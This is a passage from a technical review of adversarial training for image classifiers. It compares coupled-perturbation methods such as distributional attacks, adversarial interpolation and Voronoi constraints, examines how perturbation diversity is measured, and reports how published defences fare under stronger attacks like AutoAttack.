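Here $\nabla\ell_i$ is the loss gradient at the current perturbed image $i$, and $K_{ij}$ is a kernel that measures the similarity between images $i$ and $j$. It is 1 when the images are identical and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. The constant $h$ sets how fast $K_{ij}$ falls, and $c$ sets the strength of the coupling. With $c=0$ or $M=1$, the update is the same as PGD's.

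The term $K_{ij}\nabla\ell_j$ is the kernel-weighted gradient of another image. It moves image $i$ in a direction that raises the loss of images similar to it. The term $\nabla_{x_j}K_{ij}$ equals $\frac{2}{h}K_{ij}(x_i-x_j)$, which pushes image $i$ away from image $j$. With the grey images A (brightness 100) and B (brightness 200), this repulsion alone would darken A and brighten B, giving them opposite perturbations. Repulsion acts on the whole perturbed images rather than on their perturbations alone, so if two photographs differ by far more than the budget, its direction depends mostly on what they show.

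Repulsion also does not follow from the objective in the paper. Zheng and colleagues maximise the average loss plus $c$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the perturbed distribution μ and a reference distribution $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_\mu[\log\mu]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[\log p]$$

The first term is higher when the perturbed images are closer together, so maximising the divergence would pull them together. The repulsion comes from Stein variational gradient descent, a sampling method that reduces the same divergence. The final update reverses the sign of that method's gradient term but not of its repulsion term. The update may still be a good attack, but its success is not evidence for the argument about distributions.

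The coupling is also weak for most pairs of images. Zheng and colleagues set $h$ to the squared median distance between images divided by $\log M$, which makes the kernel equal to $1/M$ at the median distance. In their strongest MNIST attack, $M$ was 200 and $c$ was 1.1. When an image is perturbed, the gradient of another image at the median distance then has a weight of about 0.00003, compared with about 1 for the image's own gradient. Such small weights can change the sign only at pixels where the image's own gradient is close to zero. Gradients can be this small when the network is very confident, because the loss is then nearly flat. The gradients of other images may help the search leave these flat regions, which would make the attack stronger without making the perturbations more varied.

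A second version of the attack uses no gradients from other images. It pushes two images apart if they are closer than a set distance and pulls them together if they are further apart.

Both versions compare every image with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of images. For the 10,000 test images of MNIST, one step would involve 100 million pairs. Zheng and colleagues therefore shuffle the test images, divide them into batches of 100 to 200, update each batch for several steps, then reshuffle and repeat. With batches of 200, one step for all images involves 2 million pairs. Reshuffling changes which images each one is compared with, but, as in feature scattering, these usually don't include its closest neighbours.

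The table shows the accuracy of PGD-trained networks under PGD and the kernel version of the attack. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. With restarts, an image counts as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly in every run. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST budgets assume pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Data set and budget | Runs | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under the kernel attack |
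|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1 | about 92.5% | about 90.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 (a second network) | 50 | 89.49% | 88.79% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | 1 | 71.5% | 67.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | 10 | 68.54% | 65.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1 | 45.09% | 44.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 1 | 14.59% | 14.43% |

On MNIST, the advantage was about 2 percentage points in a single run and 0.7 points after 50 restarts. The two rows are for different networks, but the kernel attack with 50 restarts reduced both networks to almost the same accuracy (88.7% and 88.79%). Restarting PGD from different random points therefore seems to provide much of the benefit of the coupling. On Fashion-MNIST, more of the advantage remained after restarts.

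On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the difference was 0.11 points, or 11 images in 10,000. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the data are too complex and sparse for the test images to represent the true distribution. If they are right, this kind of coupling helps least where data density is low.

They also show perturbations of ten MNIST digits. PGD's perturbations are scattered over the whole image, while the coupled attack's are concentrated around the digit. However, they chose digits on which their attack succeeded and PGD failed even after 50 restarts, and a more concentrated pattern is not necessarily more varied. They did not train a network on these perturbations, so their results show how strong the attack is, but not whether coupling helps in adversarial training.

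*Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness* uses Stein variational gradient descent during training to draw several perturbed versions of each image, with high-loss versions more likely. The repulsion term pushes versions of the same image apart, so it favours within-input diversity. Its sign is right here because the aim is to sample from a distribution instead of moving away from one.

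### Moving an image towards a partner's features

Adversarial interpolation training, which Zhang and Xu proposed around 2020, gives each image a partner and searches within the budget for a perturbation that brings its features closer to the partner's. For an image $x_i$ with partner $x_j$, the search can be written as

$$x_i^{adv}=\arg\min_{\|x'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ d\big(h_\theta(x'),\,h_\theta(x_j)\big)$$

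where $d$ is a distance between features. The method also adjusts the label of the perturbed image before the network learns from it. The perturbation is coupled in the strict sense, since a different partner gives the search a different target.

*Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) showed that imperceptible changes to one image can make a network's internal features mimic those of another natural image. A person would still see the original object, so the original label remains correct, and the adjusted label acts more like label smoothing than a correction.

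If two images are each other's partners and swap features completely, the interpolation search has reached its goal. The optimal transport distance is then 0, which is the worst possible outcome for feature scattering. So although both methods link samples through features, a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

Interpolation can produce varied perturbations only if the partners vary, because the search does not compare perturbations with each other. An image that receives a new partner on each pass has a new target each time, which can raise within-input diversity. Two images with different partners also have different targets, although these may be close together if the partners belong to the same class.

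It does not take density into account either. With random pairing, a kind of image that makes up 1% of the training set also makes up about 1% of the targets. The perturbed images stay within the usual budget, so perturbed versions of A and B still cannot reach the grey image C (brightness 150).

Wang and Zhang (2019), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, had already perturbed both the image and the label, but without a partner. They perturb the image in a single step towards a target label. They started from the hypothesis that the size of a network's gradients is linked to its robustness, but small gradients can indicate either a robust network or gradient masking. Comparing the two methods with the same label adjustment could help show whether a partner's features add anything beyond a target class.

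The code release *PyTorch Code for "Adversarial Interpolation Training"* includes a trained CIFAR-10 network that others can attack directly. *LAFEAT*, a paper about attacks that use internal features, lists adversarial interpolation training among existing defences.

Several other methods combine interpolation with adversarial training but link samples differently. Many build on mixup, which trains a network on weighted averages of two images and of their labels. An equal mix of A and B is a grey image of brightness 150, identical to C. Mixing can therefore put training points in gaps that a perturbation within the budget cannot reach. But the average of a cat photograph and a lorry photograph looks like a double exposure, so the new point may lie outside the true data distribution and add nothing to coverage.

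Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training*, mix training images because the images become harder to attack as training proceeds. They guide the mixing with information from the previous pass through the data, which gives a higher share of attackable images than ordinary mixup. They argue that ordinary mixup encourages a network to behave linearly between classes, which helps accuracy on clean images but not robustness. In their method, other samples influence the input from which the search for an adversarial example starts.

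*Interpolated Adversarial Training* (2019) has a similar name but a different purpose. It combines adversarial training with interpolation-based training to recover some of the accuracy that adversarial training loses on clean images. The paper cites a CIFAR-10 result in which adversarial training raised the error on clean images from 6.3% to 21.6%.

Archambault, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training*, interpret mixup as closely analogous to adversarial training. In directional adversarial training, an image moves towards another image but keeps its own label. This method moves the images directly, whereas Zhang and Xu's method moves their features and limits how much the pixels can change.

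### Voronoi constraints

The Voronoi cell of a training sample contains every point that is at least as close to that sample as to any other. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, use this cell in place of the perturbation budget. They argue that fixed-size balls around the training samples cover too little of the region from which an attacker can choose. Their objective is

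$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x'\in V(x_i)}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y_i\big),\qquad V(x_i)=\big\{x':\|x'-x_i\|_p\le\|x'-z\|_p\ \text{ for all } z\in X,\ z\ne x_i\big\}$$

$X$ is the training set and $p$ sets the distance measure, with $p=2$ giving straight-line distance and $p=\infty$ giving the largest change to any pixel. In practice, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare each perturbed image only with samples of other classes, because they see no benefit in stopping the search from moving among samples with the same label. They use the 10 nearest samples from each of the other classes, which makes 90 comparisons per image for a data set with ten classes.

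Suppose A (brightness 100) and B (brightness 200) belong to different classes. The search can brighten A to 150, halfway to B, which is a change of 50 instead of 8. If the training set gains an image of B's class with brightness 120, the search can brighten A only to 110. If the new image belongs to A's class, the limit stays at 150. Other samples therefore determine which perturbations are allowed, but they do not change the loss the search maximises.

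The cells also prevent the conflicting labels that fixed budgets can produce. With a budget of 8, A covers brightnesses from 92 to 108, and an image of B's class with brightness 110 covers 102 to 118. An image with brightness 105 can then be trained toward both labels. With Voronoi constraints, the two regions meet only at 105.

The size of a cell depends on the distance to other classes, not on how many samples of the same class are nearby. An image with several close neighbours from another class but none from its own gets a small cell, even though its own class is sparse there. A large cell does not guarantee protection of the gaps inside it, because the search follows the loss, usually towards another class rather than along the gaps between samples of the same class.

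For $p=2$, the cells are convex, and a program can move a point back into its cell by solving a quadratic optimisation problem. For other distances, the cells may not be convex, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use a simpler search. It starts at the clean image, follows the gradient step by step and stops when it meets a constraint. Unlike PGD, which can keep changing other pixels after some have reached their limits, this search cannot continue along the edge of the cell, so it may miss the point with the highest loss.

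#### Experiments on planes

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell first tested the method on two parallel two-dimensional squares, one for each class, placed 2 apart. They put the training points on a grid and the test points at the centres of the grid squares, each 1 away from the nearest training points. A ball of radius 1 around a training point only just reaches these test points, so some perturbations of them fall outside every ball. The Voronoi regions contain every perturbation of a test point shorter than 1, because such a perturbation stays on its own side of the midpoint between the squares.

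They also varied the codimension, which is the number of independent directions that lead off the squares. They scored each method by its average accuracy over a range of attack sizes, with 1 being a perfect score. With codimension 10, Voronoi training scored 0.99 and PGD training 0.94. With codimension 500, the scores were 0.92 and 0.87. Each score is an average over 20 trainings of a network with 100 hidden units.

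In another test, they increased the training set for PGD training from 450 points to 1,682 and then to 6,498. This improved robustness, but only slightly when the codimension was high. Filling the gaps along the squares left most of the problem unsolved in this artificial case, because the attacker could still move off the squares in many directions.

#### Experiments on images

On MNIST, the comparison network was a published PGD model trained with a budget of 0.3. The two networks were almost equally robust to attacks up to that size. At 0.4, the Voronoi network kept 76.3% accuracy and the PGD network 2.6%. Over all tested attack sizes, the Voronoi network's average score was 0.81 and the PGD network's was 0.67.

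This comparison favours the Voronoi network, because the other network never trained on perturbations larger than 0.3. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore trained a PGD network with a budget of 0.4 for 150 passes, and it scored 0.76. The larger fixed budget accounts for 0.09 of the original 0.14 difference, and the remaining 0.05 may come from the shape of the cells. However, the Voronoi network needed only 100 passes, and a PGD network trained with the larger budget for 100 passes was much less robust to attacks below 0.3.

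On CIFAR-10, the Voronoi and PGD networks both scored 0.29, though the Voronoi network was less accurate on clean images and more robust to large perturbations. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked the networks only with FGSM and the basic iterative method, which repeats small FGSM steps, and took the lower of the two accuracies. Such limited attacks can miss gradient masking, so the robust accuracies could be too high.

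#### When the true label changes

A large cell may contain inputs whose true label differs from its training sample's. If C is missing from the training set, A's region extends to C's brightness of 150, whichever class C belongs to. Training may then teach the network to mislabel C if it belongs to B's class, or protect C if it belongs to A's. It is impossible to tell from the training data which case applies, and the method extends labels furthest where there are no samples of other classes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell do not discuss this problem.

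The problem can be large on MNIST when $p=\infty$. The images are nearly black and white, and two different digits usually differ almost completely in at least one pixel, so the distance between them is close to 1. A cell contains every point within half the distance from its sample to the nearest sample of another class, so most cells would extend about 0.5 in every direction. A change of 0.5 can turn any pure black-and-white image into a uniform grey one, which has no correct label. Because the distances are so similar, the cells may also differ little in size, in which case most of the adaptation to the data disappears. At 0.4, where the Voronoi network had its largest advantage, the contrast between black and white can fall to 0.2, but the digit remains in the image.

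*Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (2020) measures robustness using only perturbations that stay within both the Voronoi cell and a fixed budget ε. With a budget of 60, A could brighten to 150, where the cell ends, but darken only to 40, where the budget ends. The budget is therefore the tighter limit in large cells, while the cell boundary can be tighter where classes are close together. Training with this combined region would reduce the risk of wrong labels but would also restore the fixed limit in sparse regions, where the larger cells might have improved coverage.

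### Comparison of the methods

The table covers only the search for perturbations, so "no" in its label column means that the search does not use labels. The network's features still depend on labels through training.

| Method | What samples share in the search | Labels in the search | Reward for diversity | Response to density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Only the network's weights | Yes | None | None |
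| Feature scattering | Clean features of the batch, through the transport matrix | No | None; random starts can add variety | Indirect: favours features far from those of the clean batch |
| ATLD | The weights of the classifier and the discriminator | No, but they can shape the discriminator | None | Indirect: favours features that the discriminator finds more typical of perturbed images |
| Distributionally adversarial attack, kernel version | Gradients and positions of other images in the batch | Yes | Pushes perturbed images apart, but does not compare their perturbations | Indirect: close neighbours have more influence |
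| Adversarial interpolation training | The features of a partner image | No; the method adjusts the label for training | None; changing partners can add variety | None |
| Voronoi constraints | Distances to nearby samples of other classes | Yes, in the loss and in the choice of neighbours | None | Allows larger changes far from other classes, whatever the density of the sample's own class |

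## Direct measurements of perturbation diversity

None of the coupled methods directly rewards differences between perturbations, so only a measurement can show whether their perturbations vary more than PGD's. Claims about diversity are much more common than measurements of it. *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017), on networks that generate adversarial examples, suggests that more varied examples may make adversarial training more effective. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes random and learned starting points as ways to make single-step adversarial examples more diverse. The few measurements are mostly of within-input diversity, which is how much several perturbations of the same image differ.

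### Adversarial distributional training

PGD searches from different random starts tend to end close together, according to Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*. Their method, adversarial distributional training (ADT), replaces the single worst perturbation of each image with a probability distribution $p_i$ over perturbations within the budget:

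$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{p_i}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_i}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i)\big]+\lambda H(p_i)\Big\},\qquad H(p_i)=-\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_i}\big[\log p_i(\delta)\big]$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is larger when the distribution is more spread out, and λ sets its importance. Without the entropy term, the distribution would put all its probability on the perturbation with the highest loss, because an average loss cannot exceed the highest loss. Suppose an image has only two perturbations, with losses of 2.0 and 1.9. Choosing each half the time gives an average loss of 1.95 and an entropy of 0.69. This scores higher than always choosing the first if λ is above about 0.07.

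The main version of ADT draws perturbations from

$$\delta=\epsilon\cdot\tanh(\mu_i+\sigma_i r)$$

where $r$ is random noise from a normal distribution, drawn separately for each pixel value. The centre $\mu_i$ and the spread $\sigma_i$ also have one entry per pixel value, and the tanh function keeps the result within the budget. For each image, the search adjusts $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ in seven steps and uses five random samples per step to estimate the gradient. This makes training nearly five times slower than PGD training. Two other versions use a generator network to produce the perturbations and are nearly twice as fast as PGD training.

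The main version draws the noise for each pixel value independently, so it cannot represent a choice between two whole patterns. If it gives both patterns a high probability, it also gives a high probability to mixtures that take some pixels from each. The entropy term also rewards variation in pixels that do not affect the classification.

#### The distance between perturbations

Dong and colleagues generated several perturbations for each of 100 test images, some by running PGD from random starts and some by sampling from the learned distribution. The average straight-line distance between perturbations of the same image was 1.56 for PGD and 1.95 for the learned distribution. The two attacks were about equally strong, as a PGD-trained network had 50.03% accuracy against PGD and 49.97% against the learned distribution.

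For comparison, two patterns of uniform random noise would be about 1.42 apart for a CIFAR-10 image with the paper's usual budget of 8/255 and pixel values from 0 to 1. Two patterns that set each value to +8/255 or −8/255 at random would be about 2.46 apart, further than either attack's perturbations, but they would make a poor attack. If every value in every perturbation were either +8/255 or −8/255, a distance of 1.56 would mean that two perturbations differed on about 20% of the values, and 1.95 on about 31%.

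The learned distribution therefore produces perturbations that are further apart but no weaker. Part of the extra distance may be noise in pixels that matter little. Dong and colleagues also measured this on an ordinarily trained network, so the result doesn't show how far apart the perturbations are while ADT trains a robust network.

#### Robustness of ADT

Dong and colleagues measured robust accuracy by counting a test image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all six of their white-box attacks. The table compares PGD training with the main version of ADT.

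| Data set and budget | PGD training | ADT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.26% | 50.56% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 24.49% | 27.13% |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 4/255 | 73.38% | 75.55% |

ADT's advantage over PGD training fell from 2.3 percentage points in the first comparison to 0.8 when both methods used early stopping and a better weight decay setting. With these changes, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 55.01% for ADT and 54.20% for PGD training.

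Black-box attacks gave no sign of gradient masking. The strongest version of an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs reduced accuracy to 54.37% for PGD training and 56.27% for ADT, and the white-box attacks reduced it further in both cases.

In *Regional Adversarial Training for Better Robust Generalization*, Song, Fan and colleagues (2021) retested ADT as a baseline for their own method. On CIFAR-10, ADT beat PGD training by 1.5 points under a PGD attack (49.27% against 47.74%), but by only 0.4 points under a black-box attack (47.60% against 47.20%), a difference of four images out of the 1,000 tested. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, ADT was slightly worse than PGD training under a PGD attack (52.99% against 53.58%). Neither paper used AutoAttack, so all these accuracies may be too high.

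The best evidence that diversity itself contributes comes from varying λ. Dong and colleagues trained a generator version of ADT with five values of λ from 0 to 1. Increasing λ generally raised both entropy and robust accuracy, but robust accuracy fell when λ was too large. This is consistent with variety helping until the perturbations become too weak, but also with the simpler explanation that added noise smooths the loss around each image. Training on PGD perturbations with random noise of the same spread would help distinguish the two explanations.

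### Batch-in-Batch

*Batch-in-Batch* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) makes several copies of each training image and chooses their starting points together, using Latin hypercube sampling. This divides the allowed range of change for each pixel into as many equal intervals as there are copies and places exactly one copy in each interval. With four copies and a budget of 8, the intervals are −8 to −4, −4 to 0, 0 to 4 and 4 to 8. For an image with two pixels, the four starts could be (−6, 1), (−1, 7), (3, −5) and (5, −2). Independent random starts could all fall close together.

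An ordinary attack then moves each copy from its starting point. Wu and colleagues used either ten-step PGD or N-FGSM, a single-step attack that starts from noise of up to twice the budget and does not clip the result. A selection rule then determines which copies to train on.

To save computation, the method gives every image in a batch the same set of starts. It therefore makes the starts for each image differ more from one another, but the starts no longer differ between images in the batch. The final perturbations can still differ between images because the images have different gradients.

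#### Distances between starts and spread of losses

Wu and colleagues first measured the smallest straight-line distance among three starting points, over 1,000 random draws. Latin hypercube starts were further apart than independent ones, as the sampling rule implies. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, a typical distance is about 1.71 with three Latin hypercube starts and 1.42 with three independent starts. The advantage shrinks from 20% with three starts to 15% with four, and approaches zero as the number of starts grows. The measurement also leaves out the end points of the searches, which are the only points training uses.

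The second measure is the spread of losses. For each CIFAR-10 training image, Wu and colleagues generated four perturbed versions, computed the standard deviation of their losses, and averaged this over all images. Latin hypercube starts gave a larger spread than independent starts. They take this as a sign of greater diversity and of a better chance of finding the highest loss.

But a larger spread can also mean that some searches failed. Four perturbations with a loss of 2 each have no spread, while four with losses of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 have a large spread but are weaker on average. The spread also depends on the network. Networks trained with Batch-in-Batch and the rule that keeps only misclassified copies had a much smaller spread than the baselines, which Wu and colleagues take as evidence of a smoother loss. A small spread therefore counts in a network's favor but against an attack.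 By this measure, the more robust CIFAR-10 networks trained on less diverse perturbations than the baselines did.

#### The effect of the starts on accuracy

The gains in robust accuracy seem to come mainly from the selection rule. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, Wu and colleagues kept the rule and changed only the starting points. Latin hypercube sampling raised accuracy from 28.91% to 29.14% with N-FGSM and from 32.52% to 33.36% with PGD.

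The main results are consistent with this. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, plain PGD training reached 46.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training from Latin hypercube starts reached 46.39% when it kept one copy of each image and 49.61% when it kept only misclassified copies. On CIFAR-100, keeping only misclassified copies lowered accuracy from 25.23% to 23.44%, although the starts were just as varied.

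### Regional adversarial training and DIP-FAT

Song and colleagues' method, regional adversarial training, trains on points near the path of a PGD search. Let $x_f$ be the first point on the path that the network misclassifies and $x_e$ the last point of the search. The method picks a random point on the line between them and moves the image towards it by a random amount:

$$\hat{x}=x+s\,\big(\lambda x_f+(1-\lambda)x_e-x\big)$$

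Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, the scale $s$ ranges from 0 to 2, so the perturbation can be up to twice as large as the one PGD found. The method takes two such samples per image from a single PGD search, which adds little training time.

Song and colleagues call these points diverse in direction and size, but they report only accuracies. All the samples from one search lie in a plane through $x$, $x_f$ and $x_e$. If the directions from $x$ to $x_f$ and $x_e$ are 30 degrees apart, no two samples differ in direction by more than 30 degrees. The size varies much more, because $s$ can be 0.1 for one sample and 2 for another.

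Sampling raised accuracy under PGD from 47.74% to 52.59%. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss, it rose from 48.64% to 50.87%. Some of this gain may come from training on perturbations larger than the test budget. Most of the total improvement under PGD came from adding label smoothing that increases with $s$, which raised accuracy to 70.57%. When $s$ is 2, the target label gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, so the network learns to treat them as equally likely. This may flatten the loss and weaken attacks that follow its gradient.

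Wang, Xu and Wang (2020), in *Initializing Perturbations in Multiple Directions for Fast Adversarial Training*, try to diversify the starting points of single-step training. Their method, DIP-FAT, draws a random direction $w$ with one entry per class, takes one or two steps that increase the weighted sum of class scores $w\cdot f_\theta(x+\delta)$, and then takes an FGSM step. For example, with three classes and $w=(0.9,-0.5,0.1)$, the first steps mainly raise the score of the first class and lower that of the second. The next draw may have the opposite effect, so the FGSM step starts from points where the network's outputs differ.

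Wang and colleagues tested two versions, one that starts from random noise and one that starts from the perturbation left over from the previous training step. They did not measure the diversity of the starts or of the final perturbations. The table gives both versions' CIFAR-10 accuracies under PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Start | FGSM without diversified starts | DIP-FAT, one step | DIP-FAT, two steps |
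|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 45.25% | 44.05% | 45.57% |
| Previous perturbation | 42.37% | 45.26% | 45.93% |

Diversification made little difference with random noise. It helped more with reused perturbations, but the best result was only 0.7 points above FGSM with a plain random start, and training took about twice as long (54 minutes instead of 26). Because the reused perturbation comes from other images, this version is coupled by the strict definition, but the coupling is a by-product of reuse and the paper does not examine its effect.

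### Direction and catastrophic overfitting

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, measured the difference in direction between two perturbations of the same image, computed with the same network:

$$\text{Diversity}=1-\cos(\delta_a,\delta_b)$$

Feature scattering uses the same formula for the cost between features. FGSM from the clean image always gives the same perturbation, so its diversity is 0. Two patterns of independent random noise would have a diversity close to 1, because random directions are nearly perpendicular when there are thousands of pixel values.

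They tested whether greater diversity prevents catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness in single-step training. They drew two random starts for each image, computed the gradient at a mixture of the two, and added the resulting step to the first start. Robustness collapsed earlier when the second start had more weight, although diversity before the collapse was almost the same in every version. After the collapse, diversity rose to almost 1, meaning that the perturbations of one image were nearly as unrelated as random noise.

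A model can therefore have no robustness even when perturbation diversity is high. Diversity rose only after the collapse, so the experiment does not show that diversity caused it. The experiment also does not show what effect higher diversity would have had before the collapse.

Another of their experiments gives indirect evidence. They took a small or a large FGSM step from a random start and then stretched both perturbations to the same length. A smaller step leaves the final direction closer to that of the random start, so the direction should vary more from one draw to the next. If the gradient had the same signs at both starts, diversity would be about 0.85 for a step of a quarter of the budget and 0.32 for a step of three quarters. With a budget of 8/255, the best robust accuracy was 34.05% for the smaller step and 43.8% for the larger one. Making perturbations more varied with random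 noise thus seems to have made training less effective, even at equal length.

### Comparing the measures

Two measures of diversity can rank the same pairs of perturbations differently. For an image with two pixels, the perturbations (8, 8) and (1, 1) have the same direction but are 9.9 apart, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have opposite directions but are 2.8 apart. The first pair is more diverse by distance and the second by direction. Neither measure shows whether the perturbations affect the network differently.

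*NAG* (2017) describes a network that generates universal perturbations, single patterns that each fool a classifier on many images. It measures the diversity of these patterns by their effect, which is how widely the predicted labels are spread after the patterns are added. It reports 48.6% higher diversity than an earlier method, but it studies attacks, not adversarial training.

| Measure | Source | What it captures | What it misses |
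|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between perturbations | Dong and colleagues | How much their pixel values differ | Whether the differences matter to the network |
| Entropy of the learned distribution | Dong and colleagues | How widely probability is spread | Whether the spread is useful variation or noise |
| Smallest distance between starts | Wu and colleagues | How well separated the starts are | Where the searches end |
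| Standard deviation of losses | Wu and colleagues | Differences in strength | Different patterns with the same loss |
| One minus cosine similarity | Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli | Differences in direction | Size and effect |
| Spread of predicted labels | *NAG* | Variety in the wrong answers | Different patterns that lead to the same wrong answer |

### Coupled perturbations

ADT, Batch-in-Batch, regional adversarial training and DIP-FAT all aim to vary the perturbations of each image separately, so their results provide little evidence about whether coupling perturbations across images makes them more diverse. The claim that feature scattering promotes diversity is based on an illustration with two-dimensional toy data. There seems to be no published direct measurement of diversity for feature scattering or any other method designed to couple perturbations.

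A direct test could compare the perturbations that feature scattering and PGD produce for the same images on the same network, measuring diversity both within each input and across inputs. PGD perturbations of unrelated photographs may already be nearly perpendicular in pixel space, which would leave little room for feature scattering to increase diversity. In that case, differences in features or in the predicted wrong classes could be more informative, and they would relate more closely to Zhang and Wang's concern that perturbed images crowd together.

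The test would also have to separate the effect of coupling from that of the random start, part of which remains in feature scattering's perturbations. Even if the single step had the same sign at every pixel for two perturbations, the remaining noise would give them a diversity of about 0.16 by the cosine measure and, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a distance of about 0.8. Ten-step PGD leaves less of this noise, so feature scattering could score higher even if coupling had no effect. A fairer comparison would include both FGSM with the same random starts and step size and feature scattering with each image matched to itself. Any difference between the self-matched version and the full method would come from matching images to other images.

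## Robust accuracy in the authors' tests and under independent attacks

Without direct measurements of diversity, the main evidence for coupled perturbations is robust accuracy. Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation training both seemed far more robust than PGD training when their developers tested them. Other researchers later used stronger attacks and found both to be less robust than PGD training.

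### Feature scattering in the original tests

Zhang and Wang trained a Wide ResNet-28-10, a widely used image classifier, with a budget of 8/255, one attack step and label smoothing of 0.5. Their PGD baseline used seven attack steps. They attacked both networks with PGD and with CW, which runs the same search on the Carlini–Wagner margin loss

$$z_{\max}-z_y$$

Here $z_y$ is the network's score for the correct class and $z_{\max}$ is the highest score among the other classes. The attack succeeds when the margin becomes positive. The number after each attack's name in the table is its step count.

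| Data set | Training | Clean images | PGD-20 | CW-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 85.7% | 44.9% | 45.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feature scattering | 90.0% | 70.5% | 60.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 59.9% | 22.6% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Feature scattering | 73.9% | 47.2% | 30.6% |
| SVHN | PGD | 93.9% | 47.9% | 47.3% |
| SVHN | Feature scattering | 96.2% | 62.9% | 50.8% |

PGD training's accuracy hardly depends on the attack, but feature scattering's falls by 10 to 17 percentage points when CW-100 replaces PGD-20. On SVHN, this shrinks its advantage over PGD training from 15 points to 3.5. Most of the drop on SVHN comes from the extra steps, since PGD-100 already lowers accuracy to 52.0%. On CIFAR-10, most of it comes from the change of loss function, since accuracy under PGD-100 is still 68.6%. Because feature scattering's accuracy depends so much on the attack, a better attack may lower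 it further.

Zhang and Wang checked for gradient masking by testing their network on perturbations computed on other networks. Its accuracy was at least 79.8% on perturbations from a second feature scattering network, so the white-box attacks were stronger, as expected without gradient masking. However, this check can miss masking because perturbations computed on one network often fail on another, even if the other is easy to attack directly.

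### The matching experiment

The best evidence that links between images matter is an ablation by Zhang and Wang. They changed how they generated the training perturbations on CIFAR-10 and kept the other settings fixed.

| Training perturbations | Clean images | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 95.3% | 29.9% | 18.3% | 26.2% |
| Label-guided | 86.9% | 56.0% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
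| Feature scattering, each image matched to itself | 87.4% | 57.5% | 56.0% | 50.6% |
| Feature scattering, uniform matching | 90.0% | 57.1% | 54.7% | 51.4% |
| Feature scattering, optimal transport | 90.0% | 70.5% | 68.6% | 60.6% |

The label-guided version scores 11 points higher under PGD-20 than the PGD baseline in the main comparison. Much of feature scattering's 25.6-point advantage therefore seems to come from training settings that the baseline lacked, such as label smoothing and more passes through the data.

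Replacing self-matching with optimal transport raises robust accuracy by 13 points under PGD-20 and 10 points under CW-100. Zhang and Wang's account of relations between samples would predict these gains.

Uniform matching complicates that account because, even in the original tests, it couples the perturbations but gives no higher robust accuracy than self-matching under PGD-20. It spreads each clean image's share equally over all the perturbed images, so every entry of the transport matrix is $1/n^2$. The gradient then turns each perturbed image away from the average direction of the batch's clean features. Replacing one image changes that average and can change every perturbation, so the perturbations are coupled in the strict sense. Since coupling alone brought no gain, any benefit must depend on which images the transport step pairs.

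### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces many inflated results to PGD's fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Cross-entropy becomes almost flat when a network is very confident. If a network gives three classes scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct, the loss is 0.14. Multiplying all the scores by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but lowers the loss to about two billionths, and an attack then has almost no gradient to follow.

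They propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where logits are the class scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

The DLR's denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication.

Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail. Two of the attacks use Auto-PGD, which starts with a step of twice the budget, then halves it when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. One runs once with cross-entropy, and the other runs nine times with a version of the DLR that targets one wrong class at a time. The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, the Square Attack, tries random changes and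 uses only the network's output scores.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, and more than 10 points lower for 13. The table shows three of the CIFAR-10 networks.

| Test | PGD training | Feature scattering | Adversarial interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 87.14% | 89.98% | 90.25% |
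| Robust accuracy in the original paper | 47.04% | 60.6% | 68.7% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 64.42% | 71.40% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 59.12% | 66.88% |
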